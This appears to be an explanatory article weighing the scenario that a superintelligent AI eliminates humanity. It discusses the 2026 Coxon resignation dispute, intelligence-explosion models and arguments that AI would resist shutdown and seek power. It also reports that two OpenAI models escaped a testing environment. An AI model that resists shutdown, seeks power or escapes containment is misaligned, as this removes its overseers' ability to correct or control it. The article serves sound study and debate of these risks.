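# Whether a superintelligent AI could use nuclear and biological weapons to eliminate humanity, and why the scenario is usually set aside

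## What the scenario says

Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. In one version, an AI improves itself until its abilities far exceed ours, its goals conflict with human survival, and it kills everyone with weapons such as nuclear or biological ones. Nobody has built such a system. The idea stayed within a fairly small group of researchers and writers for decades. It reached a much wider public in September 2026, when a resignation at one of the leading AI companies set off an argument about whether it was credible.

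### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on training new models at Anthropic, announced on X that he was quitting the AI industry. He had spent three years in it, mostly at OpenAI. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as writing that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By the next day the announcement had more than 115 million views.

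Coxon's charge was narrower than most of the headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race, but not fake. He said researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Open's *AI could kill us all* explained that he was worried about extinction from a later generation of systems, able to improve themselves and act with growing independence, rather than from today's chatbots. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but that companies under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

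Some of his colleagues agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making an AI's goals match what its developers intend), wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of extinction within a decade above one in ten, and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, writing of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". In July, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed testing environment, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, Fortune (2026) reported.

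Sceptics said the arguments were bad and questioned the motives behind them. Two weeks after the resignation, the Associated Press surveyed the best-known doomsday scenarios in an article that ABC News ran as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). It quoted Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk. He said the arguments "don't really hold water" and called them "sci-fi" that helps the labs recruit a certain kind of person. Some critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger because it makes their products seem all-powerful, and President Trump used the word "hoax". Similarly, the summary of the science writer Philip Ball's article in the magazine Prospect, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the whole idea as a story that the AI industry imposed.

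Coxon had denied in advance that his warning was a marketing stunt. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he pointed out that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. This is fair evidence of his sincerity, but it has no bearing on whether he is right. The suspicion about the companies doesn't bear on that either, since a firm can profit from a true warning.

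During the same weeks, Coxon conceded that he needed to "work on" explaining how exactly AI would end humanity, and wrote, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios." To a sceptic this looks like an admission that there is no mechanism. Believers have a standard reply, a comparison to chess that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has made for years. Someone who plays the strongest chess program can be sure of losing without being able to name any move it will make. The comparison works only for someone who already grants that the AI is the stronger player and that a win is possible from the current position. Most of the dispute is about whether those two things are true, and it helps to state the claim in a form that people can check piece by piece.

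### The terms

Part of the confusion comes from using the same terms for different claims. The Associated Press article discussed an AI that starts a nuclear war, then people who use AI against their enemies, and reported that many researchers see the danger in the second. The two claims need different evidence. The table gives the relevant meanings.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task |
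| Intelligence explosion | A feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress speeds up |
| Extinction | The death of every human, or of so many that the species cannot recover |
| Global catastrophe | Harm on a worldwide scale that leaves survivors able to rebuild |
| Misalignment | An AI's having goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend |
| Loss of control | A situation in which AI operates outside human control, with no clear way to regain it |
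| Misuse | A person's deliberate use of AI to cause harm |

Writers on all sides blur the line between extinction and catastrophe. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both people who warn about AI and their critics use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk interchangeably. Philosophers often use "existential risk" for more than extinction. Toby Ord also counts a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. Swoboda and colleagues propose reserving the term for extinction, because that is what most of the AI debate concerns. People in the industry also talk of "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability of disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some of them mean literal extinction by it, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control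 over society.

Showing that AI could cause enormous loss of life is not enough to show that it could cause human extinction. A disaster that killed 99 percent of 8 billion people would be by far the worst event in human history, but it would leave 80 million people alive, about as many as live in Germany. The survivors might suffer terribly and might never recover, but the species would still exist. Extinction would require killing nearly all of the remaining one percent too, including people on remote islands and people who know what is happening and are trying to hide.

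Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, also uses "superintelligent AI" broadly, for models that replicate human intelligence as well as models that surpass it. Most researchers would call an AI that only matches people across a wide range of tasks "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and reserve "superintelligence" for systems well beyond that level. The scenario requires this stronger sense because it depends on an AI that can defeat every human attempt to stop it.

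Misalignment and loss of control are often discussed together, but a model can be misaligned without people losing control of it. Developers regularly find that a model behaves in ways they did not intend, and then retrain or withdraw it. They lose control only when such remedies stop working, and humanity might survive even then.

In misuse, a person supplies the harmful aim and the AI helps carry it out. Swoboda and colleagues point out that this pathway and the misalignment pathway rest on different assumptions about what the AI can do. A system well short of human ability might still help a malicious person, whereas the misalignment pathway typically assumes at least AGI, and often superintelligence.

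### How the idea developed

Most of the scenario's parts come from four works spread over sixty years. The first was by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could outdo any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He was hopeful about it, and wrote in the paper's opening sentence that human survival depended on building the machine early. He dealt with the danger briefly, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

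Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the proviso the main issue. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He used "singularity" to mean the point beyond which our existing ways of predicting the future fail. He listed the physical extinction of humanity among the possible outcomes, but did not explain in any detail why a superhuman machine would cause it, intentionally or not.

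Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, set out to fill that gap in *Superintelligence* (2014). His argument rests mainly on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not be wise or kind. The instrumental convergence thesis, which builds on earlier work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, is that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Together, these claims describe how an AI could become dangerous even if nobody designed it to be hostile. Bostrom titled one chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" The book was read well outside philosophy. Coxon came across it at school, according to the profile *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026).

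Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the bluntest version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky had already written in Time magazine in March 2023 that the likeliest result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* reprints the passage. The book added an argument from the way companies now make AI. Engineers grow a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold that this process lets nobody choose what the finished system will pursue. On that basis they call for an international halt. *The Problem* (2024), their institute's summary of its position, predicts an "unprecedented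 catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

### The argument in four premises

With the history in view, the scenario comes apart into four claims:

1. AI reaches superintelligence.
2. Its goals conflict with ours, and nobody corrects them.
3. Killing everyone serves those goals.
4. The AI can obtain means that suffice to kill everyone.

If all four premises are true, the AI has the ability, the reason and the opportunity to kill everyone, and it follows that it does. A "goal" here is a result that the system's behaviour steers toward, as a chess program steers toward checkmate, and it doesn't imply feelings or consciousness. An act can further a goal and still be a poor choice, so "serves" in the third premise has to mean that killing everyone would serve the AI's goals better than its other options, such as ignoring people, bargaining with them or keeping them under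 control.

The usual academic version of the argument is narrower than this. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument starts from the difficulty of telling a machine what we really want. They illustrate this with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. The next step is instrumental convergence, the claim that whatever goal the AI ends up with, it will probably tend to preserve itself and gather resources. An intelligence explosion then takes it past human ability. When people notice that something is wrong and try to switch it off or change its goals, it resists, because it could not achieve its goals if it were switched off. By then it can foresee and counter whatever they try.

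These steps support the first two premises. They end with people unable to regain control, which is a grave outcome but not the death of everyone. The argument for extinction also depends on the third premise, about what the AI would have reason to do, and the fourth, about what is physically possible.

Sceptics have long seized on the length of the chain. The roboticist Alan Winfield laid it out in 2014 as a string of ifs, which Scientific American later quoted with the comment that a failure at any point would cancel the apocalypse. In terms of probability, the chance that all four premises hold is

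P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1, 2 and 3).

Giving each factor a 50 percent chance yields an overall probability of about 6 percent, and giving each 90 percent yields about 66 percent. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. Each factor after the first is conditional on the earlier premises, because the premises are not independent. An AI that satisfied the first premise would be more likely to satisfy the fourth, so it would be a mistake to judge the fourth by what today's systems can do.

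If any one of its premises is false, the scenario fails, but other dangers remain. If AI never becomes superintelligent, people can still misuse it. If the first two premises are true and the third is false, we should still expect an AI that nobody can control, though people would survive, perhaps living badly. If only the fourth is false, the AI might try to cause human extinction and fail, but still cause a global catastrophe.

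Nuclear and biological weapons enter the argument only at the fourth premise, as candidates for the "means that suffice". The premise itself names no weapon, so evidence that neither would suffice would refute the scenario in its usual form without ruling out some means that nobody has thought of. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, looked for evidence of this kind in a 2025 study. Conversely, proof that a weapon could end the species would leave open whether any AI would ever have a reason to use it.

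## Would AI improve itself to superintelligence?

The scenario's first premise is that AI reaches superintelligence. People could do all of the research needed for that, but in most versions of the scenario AI takes over the research, because the intelligence explosion that Good described would leave people little time to notice and correct a fault. Whether such an explosion would happen depends on how much each improvement in AI helps with the next.

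### Chalmers's version of the argument

Good made his case in a few sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), rebuilt it as a chain of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He sorted machines into three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

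- There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

So there will be superintelligence (AI++) before too long, unless something prevents it. The timing is deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war that wrecked the world's technology, a law against the research, and an AI+ that decided not to build its own successor. The term doesn't cover cases where the ability was never there, for instance because each improvement turns out to be much harder than the last. If it did, the conclusion would be only that there will be superintelligence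 unless something prevents it. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines would choose not to continue. In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace development, which would in effect give people the means to create a defeater.

He offered two arguments that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine that obeys physical laws, so people should eventually be able to emulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that many people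 now expect artificial general intelligence within a decade, and that a few think it is already here.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent results. Having children also creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve the process to produce more intelligent children. He expected machine learning to be extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the learning process. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, so this step looks better supported now than when he wrote.

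The argument for an intelligence explosion between AI+ and AI++ depends on a "proportionality thesis", that any gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in skill at designing intelligent machines. Suppose engineers build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, it builds one 10 percent more intelligent again, and so on. The 49th machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the engineers. Now suppose the gains halve each time, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent. No machine in the series is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the engineers. The first machine is the same in both cases, so we could not tell from building an AI+ whether later gains would hold steady or shrink.

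Chalmers also saw that a runaway gain in a machine's ability to make better machines might not make it better at much else, such as solving social problems or waging war. The extinction scenario requires broader gains, since people might well be able to stop an AI that was superhuman only at programming. Chalmers answered that a system with extraordinary design ability could probably build other systems that had the missing skills.

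### A model of the feedback loop

The proportionality thesis is hard to test because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) instead use a quantity that is easier to measure, the amount of useful work AI can do on a fixed stock of computer chips. They imagine that AI has taken over all AI research and that the stock of chips then stops growing. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, which speeds up the search for still better software, but further improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

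They capture the balance between these forces in a single number, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Software efficiency here includes gains in capability, which they convert into the efficiency gain that would help research equally.) To double the software once, researchers must multiply all the work ever done by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But the automated workforce is now twice as large, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore takes

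2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

times as long as the previous one. The table works this out for a first doubling of 12 months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Ten doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | about 6 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 | about 53 years |

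Progress keeps speeding up when *r* is above 1 and gradually slows down when *r* is below 1. If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, later doublings shorten fast enough that infinitely many would fit into about 110 months. The difference is small at first, though. By the third doubling, the time would have shortened from 12 months to 9.5, which would be easy to mistake for noise.

The length of the first doubling matters as well as *r*, and Eth and Davidson expect it to be much shorter than 12 months. A company with enough chips to train a leading model can already run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expect that number to reach many millions within a few years. The first copies able to do the work might be slow, needing thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, but they expect the computation needed to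 fall quickly. For illustration, they start with a doubling time of one month. With *r* at 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days. With *r* at 0.7, progress slows from the start, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Even this slowing progress could be dangerous, because it would come when AI already matched the people who build it.

Since AI does not yet do all the research, estimates of *r* come from the record of human researchers. The most relevant estimate Eth and Davidson found comes from the research group Epoch AI, which analyzed image recognition between 2012 and 2022 and put *r* at 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and 3.5 for solvers of a standard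 logic problem. Eth and Davidson argue for raising the figure, perhaps doubling it to count improvements after a model's main training, and perhaps doubling it again to count new capabilities that efficiency figures don't measure. Their best guess for *r* is about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty.

This is some evidence for an explosion, but it's fragile. The measured range for image recognition includes values above and below 1, and the upward adjustments are rough judgements. Researchers also gained far more computing power for experiments over the years. If some of the progress came from that, crediting all of it to the growing number of researchers overestimates *r* for a world in which computing power stays fixed.

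In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden guessed that once AI had automated AI research, there would be about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year. They guessed there would be about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. So even two of the people who take the idea most seriously think the ten-year jump is fairly unlikely, at least from software alone.

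### What the model leaves out

Treating *r* as constant is a simplification, because any fixed set of chips has some best possible software, and *r* has to fall to zero as AI approaches it. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that limit to be just above human level, but nobody knows where it is. Their simple growth curves also ignore the fact that ten people working on the same problem for a month usually achieve less than one person working on it for ten months. Allowing for that would pull both the explosive and the fizzling curves closer to steady growth. People might also intervene. Eth and Davidson compare this to the pandemic, when governments tightened restrictions as infections rose and relaxed them as infections fell, which held the spread near a constant rate.

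Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that models of this type describe a "labour explosion", in which more and more AI researchers run on the same chips, each about as good as a human researcher. Having a thousand times as many competent researchers would be a huge change, but it is not the same as superintelligence. Ord regards the model as a lower bound because the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. The model doesn't describe whether they would succeed.

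Ord's main criticism is that the equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas in practice AI improves in steps. Someone has to design a system, train it and set it to work before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If every cycle takes at least, say, a week, then at most 52 fit into a year. Each adds only a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the steps are. It could do so only if the generation time shrank quickly towards zero. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in which computing speed doubles after two years, again after one more year, again after another six months, and so on, reaching infinity at the end of the fourth year.

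Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get close to zero. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but the gains from doing so would soon run out. Better methods of basic training take months to pay off, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. He thinks progress could plausibly speed up for a while as machines replaced people, then settle into steady exponential growth at a much faster rate, and finally level off.

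The extinction scenario is still possible under Ord's analysis, because it requires AI to far surpass people before its improvement slows, not to improve infinitely. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year without any explosion in the mathematical sense. His analysis undermines claims that superintelligence would arrive within hours or days more than the claim that it would arrive at all.

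### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Rendall and colleagues suggest that David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) may contain some of the strongest sceptical arguments. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes that a long period of accelerating growth would follow and produce machines many times more intelligent than people. In one model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18. Thorstad holds that claims this extraordinary need very strong evidence, and that their defenders haven't supplied it.

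His most general reason is that good ideas get harder to find. American drug research produced more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding people and money to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. Thorstad adds that artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

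The *r* model already allows for falling productivity, however, and Thorstad's own example shows that *r* can stay well above 1 even as ideas become much harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. That puts *r* for chips at around 5, close to the figures of 5 to 7 that Eth and Davidson cite for computing hardware, though they warn that these may be somewhat high. Thorstad's objection has more force over a longer run, because even a mild decline, compounded over many rounds of self-improvement, could eventually bring *r* below 1.

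Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources that go into it. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence had kept pace with transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which few people would accept.

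Whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially when measured by its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord makes this point about claims of linear progress in general. It weakens Thorstad's argument, but it equally weakens the inference from an upward-curving graph to the conclusion that an explosion has begun.

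Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is harder to answer. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, suggesting that a relatively small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that the example comes from a single, early moment in history, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was yet unable to design a computer, so the example doesn't connect intelligence with design ability in the way the thesis requires. Ord, who takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics. Returns over a limited stretch can't confirm or rule out explosive growth, because later returns can reverse the result.

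How much these objections weaken the first premise depends on how far away superintelligence is. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. If superintelligence must be as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse, which is Chalmers's standard, then it is a very long way off and Thorstad's objections apply in full. But an AI that greatly exceeded the best humans in nearly every task would satisfy the premise, and it could still fall well short of Chalmers's standard.

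### The limits of computing power

AI researchers can't know whether an idea works until they test it on chips, and the largest tests are expensive. Thorstad treats this as part of a general problem with bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of the time in a process goes to steps that AI can make instantaneous, and the rest can't go any faster, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. An automated researcher that thinks of a thousand promising experiments in an hour still has to wait for the chips to run them. More chips would require more mines, factories and power stations, which even a very capable AI could not build overnight.

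Eth and Davidson accept that the limit on experiments and the months it takes to train each new model would slow AI's self-improvement. But they reply that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less computing power. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the computing power needed to run image recognition at a given standard fell by a factor of 18. If that continued, a fixed stock of chips could support more and more experiments, and each training run could finish sooner.

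This works as long as small experiments are a good guide to how large systems behave. If the important discoveries show up only in full-scale tests, and those tests keep getting larger, more efficient computation won't help as much. Eth and Davidson hold hardware constant to isolate the effect of software, but in practice it would grow, which they say could make an explosion more likely. Chalmers allowed that a shortage of resources such as energy might stop the process, as it stops most feedback loops in nature, but he thought foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of AI+.

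### What measurements from 2026 add

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which it succeeds half the time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers record how long experts take over a range of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.

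Progress has been fast enough to exceed what the test can measure. Most of the tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR added longer ones in an update called Time Horizon 1.1. But in August 2026 Ord noted that the longest tasks still took people only 16 hours, and that METR said the test could not measure horizons beyond that.

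A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, calculated from the update that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, or doubling about every 3.6 months, up from about threefold a year before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, arguing that companies had got a temporary boost by putting more of their computing power into reinforcement learning.

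A model's time horizon can grow very fast simply because the model fails less often. Ord explains that the measure behaves rather like the average time between a machine's failures. A model that fails at random in one hour of work out of ten has an even chance of finishing a task of about 6.6 hours. If it failed in only one hour out of a hundred, its time horizon would rise to about 69 hours. With no failures, its time horizon would be infinite, but the model would only be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. It might still be poor at learning from experience or thinking of anything new.

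Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress had not accelerated in the same way on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no outside tools, although there was too little earlier data to be sure. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to check. Chalmers worried about this situation, in which some abilities improve rapidly and the rest do not. But programming is one of the abilities that a feedback loop in AI research would need most, so the narrowness of the gains is a better argument against imminent superintelligence than against the start of a loop.

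Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a loop are arguably already visible, because so much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. AI does help to build AI, but it doesn't follow that the process could sustain itself. Companies have been spending more on chips every year, and progress that comes from larger budgets would slow if the budgets stopped growing. In a self-sustaining explosion, the improvements made by AI would by themselves keep shortening the time to the next improvement, without more money or hardware. A steady doubling time of 3.6 months is extremely fast, but it is the constant pattern in the middle row of the table. Even a rising growth rate would be ambiguous while spending was also rising.

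AI companies could provide better evidence by measuring how much faster their research goes with AI than without it on the same chips, and whether that advantage grows with each new model. Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times as well, since the most extreme kind of explosion is impossible unless those keep falling. Without such figures, forecasts still cover a very wide range. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from more than 100 experts, thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research.

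AI could also become superintelligent through fast, steady progress that people keep funding. The first premise would then be true without an intelligence explosion. But people would have more generations of weaker systems to study, and more chances to learn what goals those systems pursued before facing one they could not stop.

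## Would a superintelligent AI have goals that threaten people?

The scenario's second premise is that a superintelligent AI's goals conflict with ours and that nobody corrects them. The developers never intended this conflict, which distinguishes the scenario from misuse, where a person gives an AI a destructive goal. The usual reason for expecting such a conflict is Bostrom's two theses, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Together they suggest that we can't count on a very intelligent AI to share our goals, and that even a harmless-sounding goal could set it against people.

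### From chess robots to paperclips

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave the year before, Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess, which was about the most harmless goal he could think of. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it will act to prevent that. It also has reason to copy itself onto other machines and to acquire energy and matter, regardless of who gets hurt. Omohundro compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

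The paper behind the lecture, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), calls these tendencies "drives" and explains that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. As he pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), most people have good reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

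Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An AI could be very good at all three and use that ability to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted above all to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also thought the thesis could hold even if there are objective moral truths that move anyone who fully understands them, because an AI might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to understand them.

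His best-known example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The table applies the five means he thought an AI would use to pursue most goals to this example, and includes some of the exceptions he recognised.

| Means | How it helps to make paperclips | When the AI might not pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | After a shutdown the AI makes no more paperclips | A copy with the same goal can carry on |
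| Keeping its final goal | With a different goal, it would make fewer paperclips later | Others will make a deal only if it adopts a new goal, such as keeping promises |
| Greater intelligence | It makes better decisions | It can rely on good advice, or the improvement costs too much |
| Better technology | It gets more paperclips from the same metal | Development costs more than it gains |
| More resources | It has more metal and energy to use | Rivals already hold them, or it lacks a cheap way to collect them |

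People matter to this AI for two reasons. They might switch it off or change its goal, and they are made of matter it could use. In a line of Yudkowsky's that philosophers often quote, the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but it has another use for your atoms. The third premise concerns whether these reasons would lead it to kill everyone.

A more modest goal is less of a safeguard than it seems. Bostrom considered an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could keep using resources to recount them, because each count would make it very slightly more certain of success. If it cared about nothing else and using resources had no downside, it would never have a reason to stop. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments of this kind need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.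 Recounting the paperclips promotes the AI's goal if even a tiny rise in the probability of success counts, but by that standard almost everything promotes almost every goal.

All these examples assume that an advanced AI would pursue its goals consistently and without limit. Omohundro argued that it would, because inconsistent agents lose out. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles, and others can take advantage of that. He thought a self-improving AI would notice and remove such weaknesses. Bostrom replied that an agent has little reason to spend effort fixing all its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit them.

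A simpler reason is that people want systems that pursue goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) observes that a language model on its own isn't much of an agent, but developers can build it into a system that takes an instruction, makes a plan and carries it out. Such systems can replace human labour, so companies can make a lot of money building them.

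### Why most possible goals favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses the intuition about shutdown mathematically. For example, suppose that an AI can end up in one of four lasting situations, A, B, C and D. If it lets people switch it off, it ends up in A. If it stays on, it can choose between B, C and D. Now assign each situation a different reward at random, and assume that the AI always heads for the highest.

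There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. In 6 of them, A has the highest reward, so the AI does best by accepting the shutdown. In the other 18, or three quarters of the total, it does best by staying on, even though we assumed nothing about what the AI values. If staying on kept a thousand situations open, it would be best in 1,000 of every 1,001 cases.

The general proofs use the same kind of symmetry. For any assignment of rewards that makes shutdown best, swapping A's reward with B's gives an assignment that makes staying on best. Goals that favour shutdown therefore can't be in the majority, and when there are two or more alternatives to shutdown, the goals that favour staying on outnumber them. Turner and his colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If they keep the rules but replace the usual score with a random reward for each lasting outcome, most rewards still favour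 avoiding the ghosts. This is because a player who survives can reach thousands of outcomes besides the one "game over" screen that follows getting caught.

They call this power-seeking because they define an agent's power in a given situation as, roughly, how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Money gives people power in this sense, and physical restraint takes it away.

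The results hold for an ideal agent that always makes the best possible choice in a simplified world. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about the long run. An agent that cared only about the next moment would have no such tendency, because it would give no weight to later options. Real systems are rarely ideal in this way, though the paper predicts that its main conclusions will carry over to them.

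Keeping options open can also be harmless or even careful. The same mathematics suggests that a robot crossing a room would usually avoid breaking a vase, since a broken vase rules out every future in which the vase is whole. Turner and his colleagues conjectured that ideal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but wrote that they did not yet understand formally when power-seeking would lead an AI to disempower anyone. Their theorems give good support to the claim that most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, but much less to the claim that most possible AIs would try to take over.

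### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom conflated. One is that resources or power would be useful to an AI if it had them. The other is that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them, which also depends on the downsides, the chance of failure and the alternatives. Gallow's example is that most of us could do more of what we want if we had a billion dollars, yet few of us try to become billionaires. Similarly, if an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources or improve its own mind would delay the milk.

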